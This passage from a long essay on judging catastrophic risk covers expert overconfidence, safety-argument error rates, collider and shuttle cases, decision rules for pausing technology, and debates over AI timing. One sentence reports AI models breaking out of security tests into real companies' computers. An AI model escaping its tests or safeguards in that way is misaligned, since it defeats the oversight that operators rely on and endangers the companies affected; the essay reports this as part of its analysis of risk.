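The shuttle programme also shows how rewards for speed can change a standard without anyone deciding to lower it. NASA at first certified an engine part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Officials set the new limit at that same figure and dropped the requirement that samples last twice as long. Later they argued that a crack was only a maintenance problem and that only a broken blade counted as a failure. Feynman thought the pressure to relax the rules came from the launch schedule, which engineers could not meet under the original ones.

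A field can become overconfident even if everyone in it is honest, because optimists are more likely to join it. Suppose a hundred equally informed scientists estimate how hard a problem is, and their guesses scatter evenly around the truth. The ten who think it easiest are the most likely to spend their careers on it, and their average estimate will be too low even though no one reasoned badly. The same applies to danger, since people who think a technology is likely to kill them are less likely to build it. This mechanism has less direct evidence behind it than the inside view does, and it can also work in reverse. People who choose to study catastrophic risks probably found them alarming to begin with, so their estimates need the same correction in the opposite direction.

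People learn how confident to be by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong. They can't practice this way with rare disasters, and a run of successes may teach them very little. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger* was lost. If the engineers were right that the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, all 24 flights still had a 79 percent chance of succeeding, so the clean record was hardly any help in choosing between their figure and management's. The eroded seals were much better evidence, as near failures usually are, but only for people who treated them as warnings.

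Good judgment is still possible. In Bailey's data, six national laboratories that regularly compare physical standards had far fewer extreme disagreements than other groups, although they did no better when measuring substances such as mercury in salmon. Feynman praised the shuttle's flight software, which a separate group tested the way a hostile customer would. That group's late tests had found serious errors only about six times. The programmers worked for the same agency as the people who certified the O-rings, but they treated each error as a serious failure and looked for its origin.

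### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Calculations are the usual answer to a danger nobody has experienced. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low calculated probability can be misleading even when the people who calculated it were careful. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X on the assumption that A is true, written P(X|A). A decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe after allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed:

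P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed adds one in a thousand times one in ten thousand, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. In their own example, Ord and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed at one in a thousand, which raises the total to about one in a million.

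Almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the analysts' argument is wrong, so making the reported number smaller hardly helps. If they improved their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total risk would still be about one in ten million. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist discussing collider safety at Oxford spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. A decision-maker can learn little from a figure that small, because the risk depends almost entirely on whether the argument behind it is right.

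Ord and colleagues offer rough comparisons for how often such arguments are flawed. Journals retract few papers, but one statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues recommend checking separately for errors in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not account for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, and checking his arithmetic more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

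When a risk estimate is a middling probability, a flaw in the reasoning could just as easily mean that the danger is lower than reported as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. This reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism for harm, the paper argues, not dropping the pencil looks equally dangerous, so the two risks cancel out. The paper also applies its formula to its own argument. Even if that argument had a 90 percent chance of being wrong, a one in a billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million in the paper's example.

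The formula's weakness is that its result depends mostly on P(X|not A), the danger if the argument fails, which usually nobody knows. Many flaws are harmless, since a proof can contain a mistake and still reach a true conclusion. A critic can make almost any experiment look reckless by choosing a high value, while a developer can choose a low one to make it look safe. The formula is most useful for identifying which number the two sides disagree about.

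### The atmosphere and the colliders

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to other physicists planning the atomic bomb that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen fuse, setting off a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen, and work on the bomb continued. The best-known written analysis, the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first atomic explosion.

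The reaction can spread only if fusing nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to believe, and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. The ratio of energy lost to energy released fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at temperatures that only much larger bombs could produce. They argued that another form of energy loss would then raise the ratio again. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

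The conclusion was correct and the theory behind it was fairly simple, but in 1942 Bethe could not reasonably have put the risk of ignition as low as one in a billion. If he had allowed a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of ignition in that case, the risk of killing everyone on Earth would have been one in 100,000. These numbers are illustrative, and Bethe always maintained that ignition was impossible. Assuming the worst about nitrogen protected the physicists against an error in that quantity, but not against a process they had left out, which is why the report called for experiments.

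Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, some people feared that collisions might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole planet into strange matter too. An influential safety analysis argued that high-energy particles from space cause similar collisions all the time, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

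The argument did have a gap. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this using the ages of planets and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports both sides, because experts had missed a serious flaw in a safety case with the whole planet at stake, but fixing it did not reveal any danger.

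The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some feared might create a black hole, was better designed because each of its three arguments covered part of the risk that the others were wrong. The first was that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. The second was that if it did not, it should lose its electric charge only in ways that made existing stars good evidence of safety. The third was that, even if both of these were wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that any such black hole would grow too slowly to matter. If two arguments are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues still thought the report should not settle the question.

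Independence is hard to establish, however. Birge trusted a value for the speed of light because four methods agreed on it, but all four were wrong in the same direction. Scientists who know what answer their colleagues reached may stop checking when they reach it too. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest splitting reviewers into two teams, one to assess the risk and the other to try to prove that it is real.

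### When experts were too pessimistic

Experts have also underestimated how quickly a technology would arrive. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had done much to explain the atom, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one nine years later, in December 1942.

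Rutherford was right that the method he knew, firing protons at atoms, uses far more energy than it releases. But he wrongly treated it as the only method, although his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. This is another example of the inside view, which made him too pessimistic because the better method lay outside his own work.

AI has recently surprised experts in the same way. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years, but it took three. "I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution" (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026) recounts how OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of half of one of those problems, on the mathematical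 foundations of quantum Yang–Mills theory, in October 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

Scientists can also overestimate danger. Some biologists in the 1970s feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and spread disease or cancer. Half a century of experiments in thousands of laboratories has caused no known epidemic, and biologists now think most of the early fears were exaggerated. The lack of an epidemic is only partial evidence of this, since precautions may have helped and a disaster with a one in ten chance of happening usually won't happen. Experiments on how the modified bacteria behaved are stronger evidence because they tested the feared mechanism directly.

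These cases show that researchers are not always too optimistic. Multiplying every estimate of danger by a hundred would have stopped work on insulin-producing bacteria, and doubling every predicted timeline would have been badly wrong for AI and mathematics.

### Building it and making it safe

Misjudging how soon people can build a technology is a different error from misjudging how hard it is to make safe. The planning fallacy concerns a group's forecast of its own task, but a technology's arrival date depends on whichever group succeeds first, by any method, including one nobody has thought of yet. Rutherford's forecast about atomic power would therefore fail if he was wrong about just one route to it. For the same reason, a field can move faster than outsiders expected even if every team in it finishes later than it promised.

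A safe technology has to avoid every serious way of failing, including the ones nobody has listed. If researchers have missed one, the technology is more dangerous than they think. They may also have missed a way to build it, which tends to make it arrive sooner than they expect. But unforeseen obstacles delay many projects, and someone may find an unexpectedly easy safeguard. The biologists of the 1970s also worried about failures that turned out not to matter.

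Developers also get better feedback on a system's mathematical ability than on its safety. Mathematicians can use a proof checker to find out within hours whether an AI system's argument is valid, so developers can keep trying until the system produces one that is. They have no comparable test for whether a system will behave well in situations they have not imagined. In the same year that AI exceeded expectations in mathematics, models broke out of security tests and into real companies' computers, partly because the people running those tests had misjudged their own safeguards.

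The history of atomic power is a reason for developers who know about the planning fallacy not to count on delays giving them more time for safety work than the schedule suggests. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom late in 1938, five years after Rutherford's speech, and within another seven years atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

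## When does the chance of disaster justify waiting?

Even a good estimate of a technology's danger does not settle what to do about it. People who think a chance of disaster justifies waiting usually argue that the expected losses exceed the expected gains, that people who cannot calculate the odds should guard against the worst outcome, or that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their agreement. If one of these arguments fails to justify a pause, another still might.

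### Weighing gains against losses

Suppose that a technology will bring a gain G if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster, and that the chance of disaster is p. The expected value of going ahead is the average of the two outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

If never building the technology counts as zero, going ahead is better only when this figure is positive, which means only when

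p < G / (G + L)

If a disaster would be ten times as bad as success would be good, waiting is justified when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If it would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000.

Let G be 100, L be 1,000 and p be 10 percent. Going ahead now is worth 90 minus 100, or −10, which is slightly worse than never building. But the developers could also wait. Suppose that waiting costs 5, because the benefits arrive late. Its value then depends on what happens in the meantime:

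- If the developers find out for certain whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 85. Nine times in ten they go ahead and gain 100, otherwise they give the project up, and either way they have paid 5.
- If they learn nothing for certain but build safeguards that halve the risk, waiting and then going ahead is worth 95 minus 50 minus 5, or 40.
- If they learn and build nothing, and then go ahead anyway, waiting is worth −15.

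A pause is therefore worth what people learn or build during it. The knowledge need not be perfect. A test that identified nine in ten dangerous technologies but wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe ones as dangerous would still make waiting worth 57.

The threshold compares building now with never building, so a project whose risk is below it may still be worth delaying. If the risk were 2 percent, far below the threshold, going ahead now would be worth 78, but waiting to halve the risk would be worth 84. In this example, a pause that halves the risk is better than building now whenever the risk is above about 0.9 percent.

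The developers can use the same numbers to decide when to stop waiting. Waiting another year, at a loss of 5, is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of disaster by about half a percentage point, since 5 is roughly 0.45 percent of 1,100, the difference in value between success and disaster. Once another year would reduce the risk by less than that, they should build if the risk is under 9 percent and give up otherwise.

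Disagreement among experts can also affect whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that half of them think disaster is impossible, the other half put the chance at 20 percent, and a decision-maker trusts both camps equally. The average is still 10 percent, so going ahead now is still worth −10. But if a year's research would show which camp is right, waiting is worth 45, because the developers would build if disaster was impossible and stop if the chance was 20 percent. Disagreement that research could settle is therefore a reason to wait, though some people treat it as a reason to continue.

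### Keeping the choice open

Delaying an irreversible decision can be valuable because it leaves time to learn. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. A landowner who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but one who develops it cannot undo the decision. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not on risk aversion, since the extra value exists even for someone who cares only about the average result.

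Many decisions about technology can be reversed only if the decision was to wait. For example, a company that withholds an AI model can publish it next year, but once it has published the model, it cannot recall the copies.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning, and this condition is often missing in disputes about pauses. If people can learn about a technology only by building it, they learn nothing during a pause and end up with the −15 of the example. Waiting would have helped the Castle Bravo planners only if someone had used the time to measure fallout. In such cases the argument supports a trial small enough that everyone survives its failure, or other research, and the case for a pause depends on how good the plan is for using the time.

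Inaction can be irreversible too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, who pointed out that greenhouse gases stay in the air for a century or more, so a government that delays cutting emissions makes a commitment it can't easily reverse. Option value is a reason to choose whichever course is easiest to undo, which is not always the slower one.

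### Heeding the worse forecast

These calculations need a value for p, and for a new technology there may be no reliable one. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas proposed a rule for such cases, which he called a heuristic of fear. He argued that when a technology could affect the whole future of humanity, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of great benefit.

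Jonas had several reasons for his rule. Technology advances in large, fast steps that leave little time to correct mistakes. A development also gathers momentum, so people are freer at its first step than at any later one. He also thought that nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence to improve its condition, although people may take desperate risks to escape a greater evil. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), Jonas had already argued that people have a duty to seek knowledge to match the reach of the new technology, so his rule was not a plea for ignorance.

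He defended people who warn of disasters that never come. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*. He thought it unjust to mock alarmists because things turned out well. This defense is fair when people acted on the warning, but anyone who raises a false alarm can use it too, so a warning needs support other than the fact that nothing happened.

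The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that people who systematically discount good news will form distorted beliefs. This is a good objection to a rule about what to believe, but a weaker one to a rule about what to do. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines that you check a revolver, find it empty and say you know it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger, it is reasonable to refuse. The evidence is the same as before, but the consequences of being wrong are now much worse.

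Decision theorists have a stricter version of Jonas's rule, called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, but it is too cautious as a general rule. Given a choice between a gamble that pays 7 or 6 and one that pays 15 or 5, someone following maximin takes the first, however unlikely the 5 is. In the worked example, that person would never build the technology, no matter how small the risk. They would also refuse to pay 5 for a perfect safety test, because the technology might fail it, leaving them 5 worse off than if they had never considered the project.

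The philosopher Stephen Gardiner rescued maximin by limiting it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he drew on John Rawls's theory of justice for four conditions under which it is reasonable to choose by the worst case. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, they are:

- The decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates of them.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
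- The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes in question are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. He thought that people who argue over climate policy mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than about the principle itself. The disputes over particle colliders were also about the conditions. The destruction of the Earth is plainly unacceptable, and most people could live without the physics, so the argument was almost entirely about whether the threat was realistic. With AI, people also disagree about the second condition. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares a lot about the gains, so Gardiner's principle gives that person no reason to stop.

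### Does precaution forbid everything?

Governments use looser versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further, declaring that people should take precautionary measures even without scientific proof of cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

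In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known criticism of the principle, which is that its strong form "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment. A regulator who demands more testing protects patients from harmful drugs but keeps other patients waiting for good ones. Taken literally, the principle forbids approving a new drug, delaying it, and any option in between.

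Sunstein then offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the principle useful. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what they would miss without it. They tend to think of nature as benign. They fear dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, more than those that don't, such as heat waves. They also look at one risk at a time and forget the side effects of preventing it. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because its users overlook some of the risks.

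Gardiner's conditions answer much of this, because his principle applies only to realistic threats of something unacceptable, when the alternative is tolerable. Having to wait longer for a better phone is not such a threat. But the philosopher Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that this answer is incomplete, because a precaution can itself pose a realistic threat of something unacceptable. Steel also thinks that Gardiner made his core case too easy. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and requires little sacrifice, almost any sensible rule recommends it, so the case gives no guidance for the usual situation, in which precautions require large sacrifices and may not work.

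Steel's own version of the precautionary principle starts from the idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Anyone applying it must specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution follows. Steel adds two tests to keep the precaution in proportion. Under the consistency test, the principle as specified must not also recommend against the precaution. Under the efficiency test, people should choose the least costly precaution among those that pass.

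A pause in AI development shows how the consistency test works. Suppose the rule is that people should suspend any activity if there is scientific evidence that it could cause human extinction. Critics of a pause usually say that it would slow growth and delay medical treatments. Those harms are real but fall short of extinction, so the rule gives no reason to reject the pause. If critics had comparable evidence that the pause itself could lead to extinction, perhaps by leaving people without a defence against some other threat, the rule would require both stopping and continuing AI development. Its supporters would then need a different rule or a different precaution.

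This answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, although people still have to judge which harms belong in the same class. Sunstein also argues that weaker versions are trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before taking precautions. Past cases count against this claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites asbestos, whose link to lung disease regulators disregarded for want of proof until it was too late for many people. Steel reviewed supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that regulators had often done nothing or taken a mild, easily reversed step, such as putting a warning label on saccharin. These cases are good evidence of a bias towards delay in regulating pollutants and consumer products, but weaker evidence about technologies that might themselves save many lives.

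Other critics argue that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with basic rules of choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends a proof of this by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One version ranks options only by their chance of catastrophe, so options with equal chances count as equally acceptable. Suppose two reactor designs are equally likely to melt down, but one breaks down less often in ordinary use. Everyone should prefer the more reliable design, but under this version neither is better. Stewart shows that the conflict remains when people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes, which are the cases that defenders of precaution care about most.

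Stewart acknowledges that a defender can repair this version by letting ordinary considerations break ties. But if they count only as tie-breakers, no benefit, however large, could justify even the slightest increase in the chance of catastrophe. A workable principle has to allow benefits to be weighed against that chance.

### Between the average and the worst case

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that nobody knows the probabilities, and the other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The philosopher Lara Buchak develops the second reason into an alternative to the precautionary principle. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she argues that reasonable people differ in how they trade safety against opportunity, just as they differ in what they enjoy,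 and that expected value calculations don't account for this difference.

Her method starts with an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the improvement's probability. Someone who cares only about the average uses the probability itself as the weight. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the probability. In the worked example, the worst outcome of going ahead is −1,000, and there is a 90 percent chance of doing 1,100 better. The cautious value is −1,000 + 0.9² × 1,100, or −109, compared with an average of −10.

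| Option | Average value | Cautious value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | −10 | −109 | −1,000 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn for certain | 85 | 76 | −5 |
| Wait and halve the risk | 40 | −12 | −1,005 |
| Wait, learn nothing, go ahead | −15 | −114 | −1,005 |

The cautious person still considers a conclusive safety test well worthwhile, whereas someone following maximin would refuse it. But halving the risk is no longer enough, and a developer would have to reduce it further before the cautious person agreed to go ahead. Two people who accept the same estimate of the danger can therefore rationally disagree about whether a pause has achieved enough.

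Buchak then asks whose attitude toward risk should count when a decision falls on other people. She answers that decision-makers should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless they know otherwise. A driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken should ask the passengers before driving them anyway, but need not ask before making them late by getting the belts repaired. The assumption matters most for future generations, because nobody can ask them. In a simplified climate example, Buchak supposes that unrestricted emissions bring a 5 percent chance of severe warming, and that limiting them cuts this to 1 percent but reduces prosperity. Even future people do better on average without the limits, but if they are cautious, the limits are better for them.

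Buchak's rough guess is that a reasonable person can care at most about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. Giving all the weight to the worst case exceeds that limit, because it leaves no room for ambition. Her default is also open to challenge, since someone who would have gained a great deal from a risk might complain that nobody took it. She admits she cannot fully explain why that complaint seems weaker than a victim's.

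### Risks that people have not agreed to

Adding gains and losses together hides who receives them. The gain of 100 might go to a company's customers and the loss of 1,000 fall on people in another country, and the total would be the same. At Bikini, the United States expected to gain security, while the Marshallese, who had no say, bore much of the danger. Even if the test's total benefits had exceeded its harms, the people of Rongelap would still have had reason to object to being harmed for others' benefit.

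Thomas Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, explains why. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Under this theory, we compare individual people's objections to a principle, and may not add up small benefits to many people to outweigh a grave harm to one. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing the technician would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. He thinks the rescuers should switch off the broadcast however many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as the technician's.

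Contractualism can forbid far too much when applied to risk. Traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, including some who never drove. A pedestrian who is killed loses more than any driver would lose by walking. If contractualists compare what actually happens to people, the victim has the stronger objection, so driving is wrong, along with aviation, construction and much of modern life. Scanlon originally judged risks this way but later changed his position, and many contractualists now compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Nearly everyone can expect to gain more from having roads than they lose from a small chance of dying on them, so nobody can reasonably reject a principle that permits careful driving.

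Judging by prospects also has a problem. A lottery that selected one citizen in ten million for fatal medical experiments that lengthen everyone else's life would improve each person's prospects, yet few people would accept it. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the outcome view as still plausible, but admits that the view must explain why so many valuable activities are permissible. Steuwer doubts that it helps to frame the question as a choice between prospects and outcomes.

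Another way to permit driving would be to say that a right against harm applies only when the probability of harm is high enough. But the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* observes that nobody has found a credible way to set that threshold, and that setting one without considering the benefits makes little sense. A one in a million chance of killing someone may be acceptable when driving an ambulance but not when playing a prank.

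Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, gives a better account. He starts from the position that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which good enough reasons can override. Exposing someone to risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly fits this description, because most people impose the risk on one another, nearly all of them benefit from roads, and the law requires licences and insurance.

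Bravo failed this test completely, because the islanders imposed no comparable risk on Americans and got nothing they had asked for in return. A technology that could kill people everywhere is a harder case, because its developers can say that everyone will share the benefits. But they would have to show that the benefits will reach the people at risk, and they could not compensate those who died. People's prospects also differ, so a patient with an incurable disease may welcome a gamble that the parents of a healthy child would refuse.

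Hansson's view requires a reason that a developer could give to each person exposed to the danger. It does not require each person's consent, because a single refusal could then stop any project. That total benefits exceed total harms does not count as such a reason. The objection that developers lack an adequate reason can therefore apply even when p is well below the threshold. Developers can resolve it without changing p by sharing the gains fairly or moving the danger away from people who get nothing from the project.

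### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the outcome often depends on who has to produce it. In the worked example, if nobody knows the risk, the work goes ahead when critics must prove that the risk is above 9 percent, but stops when developers must prove that it is below 9 percent. The evening before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against flying in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice.

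Scientists normally put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists. This keeps errors out of textbooks, but Hansson argues it is the wrong standard for deciding what to do about a possible danger. Preliminary evidence that a chemical causes cancer may be too weak for a textbook but still strong enough to justify changing a factory's process.

People can also easily mistake a failure to find harm for proof of safety. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent among 1,000 people. No study could distinguish the five extra cases from chance. As a rough rule, studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing risk. A substance could therefore raise deaths from a disease from 10 to 11 in every 100 people without anyone noticing.

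The burden of proof also affects how much people find out about risks. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems. A maker who needs approval, as makers of new medicines do in most countries, has a reason to investigate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual proposal is that developers show safety only to some stated threshold. Critics object that nobody can prove a technology safe, so placing the burden on developers would end all progress, but that would be true only if the standard were certainty.

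That standard could follow the threshold formula, which becomes stricter as the possible loss grows. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden between critics, who must first give some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and developers, who must then supply information about the activity before they can get approval. This seems the fairest arrangement, because developers know most about their own product but should not have to respond to every harm that someone can imagine.

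### Tiny chances of vast losses

Invented stories are a serious problem for the expected value argument. If the gain is 100 and the loss is a trillion, a one in a billion chance of disaster is enough to forbid the work. Anyone could then block a project by imagining a terrible enough outcome. A developer could also justify a project by claiming that humanity has a one in a billion chance of dying out without the technology. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks someone into handing over money by promising an astronomically large reward.

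Defenders of precaution therefore require a threat to be plausible before it counts. Hopster lists several names for this condition, including the philosopher Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". One way to apply it is to ignore every probability below a fixed limit, but small risks add up. If the limit were one in a million, a thousand separate projects could each fall just below it and together carry a risk of about one in a thousand.

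The case for waiting is stronger when someone can explain how the disaster would happen. The philosopher David Resnik holds that a threat is plausible when there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedent, analogy or agreement with established theory, even if nobody can say how probable it is. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere met that standard because physicists could name the reaction that would cause it. LSE's *Risky Business* reserves the precautionary principle for total and irreversible ruin and leaves local risks to ordinary management.

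People in the field consider some of the dangers in current disputes far from tiny. In the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They may be wrong, for the reasons that experts misjudge their own work. But a 10 percent risk is enough to justify waiting in the worked example, where the loss is only ten times the gain.

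## What is lost by waiting?

In the worked example, waiting meant a loss of 5 on a scale where success was worth 100. That figure was arbitrary, and people who favour going ahead argue that the loss is often much larger. If a technology would save lives, people it could have saved die while its developers prepare. Developers may also be unable to make it safe without building it, and a badly designed pause can leave the world in more danger than before.

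### The people who die in the meantime

About 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose that a technology would have saved all of them, but that launching it might kill everyone. Let p be the chance of disaster if developers launch now, q the chance if they launch in a year, and m the share of people who die during that year. An average person's chance of living to benefit is 1 − p with an immediate launch and (1 − m) × (1 − q) with a delayed one. For people alive today, waiting is better only if

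p − q > m × (1 − q)

When the remaining risk of a disaster that kills everyone is small, a year's delay must cut that risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is close to the share of people who die in a year. When the remaining risk is 50 percent, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough, because there is an even chance that the people who died waiting would have died in the disaster anyway.

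The result depends on how many people the technology would save and how long they would then live. If it could save only one in ten of the people who die each year, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.075 percentage points. If the technology adds ten years to each life, someone who dies waiting misses those ten years, but a victim of the disaster loses them plus about 40 years of ordinary life. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.15 points. If clinical trials would hold up the cures anyway, pausing the research for a year may postpone them by less than a year.

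Bostrom (2026) reasons similarly about AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then increase life expectancy if the chance x that AI kills everyone is below 97 percent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If successful AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

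These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. If developers can instead wait while safety research lowers the risk, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. A long wait adds little when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it.

But Bostrom's formula overstates what is lost by waiting. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. Today's death rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive now will die decades from now. Suppose that the initial risk is 20 percent and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula then gives a best delay of about eight months, but with a death rate of 0.75 percent it gives about eleven years. The best delay is somewhat shorter than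 eleven years, since today's population would die faster as it aged, but it is much closer to eleven years than to eight months.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. But beliefs about the danger can matter more than age. In his reply, *Full speed ahead*, the 58-year-old mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65.

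The 97 percent limit also doesn't account for who dies and who benefits. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject that plan, since the victims could object that other people's long lives don't make up for their deaths. A gamble that everyone shares is easier to defend, but it still puts people at risk who never agreed to it.

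### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion 23 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of that future, while extinction loses all of it. On this reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years (one percent of a billion).

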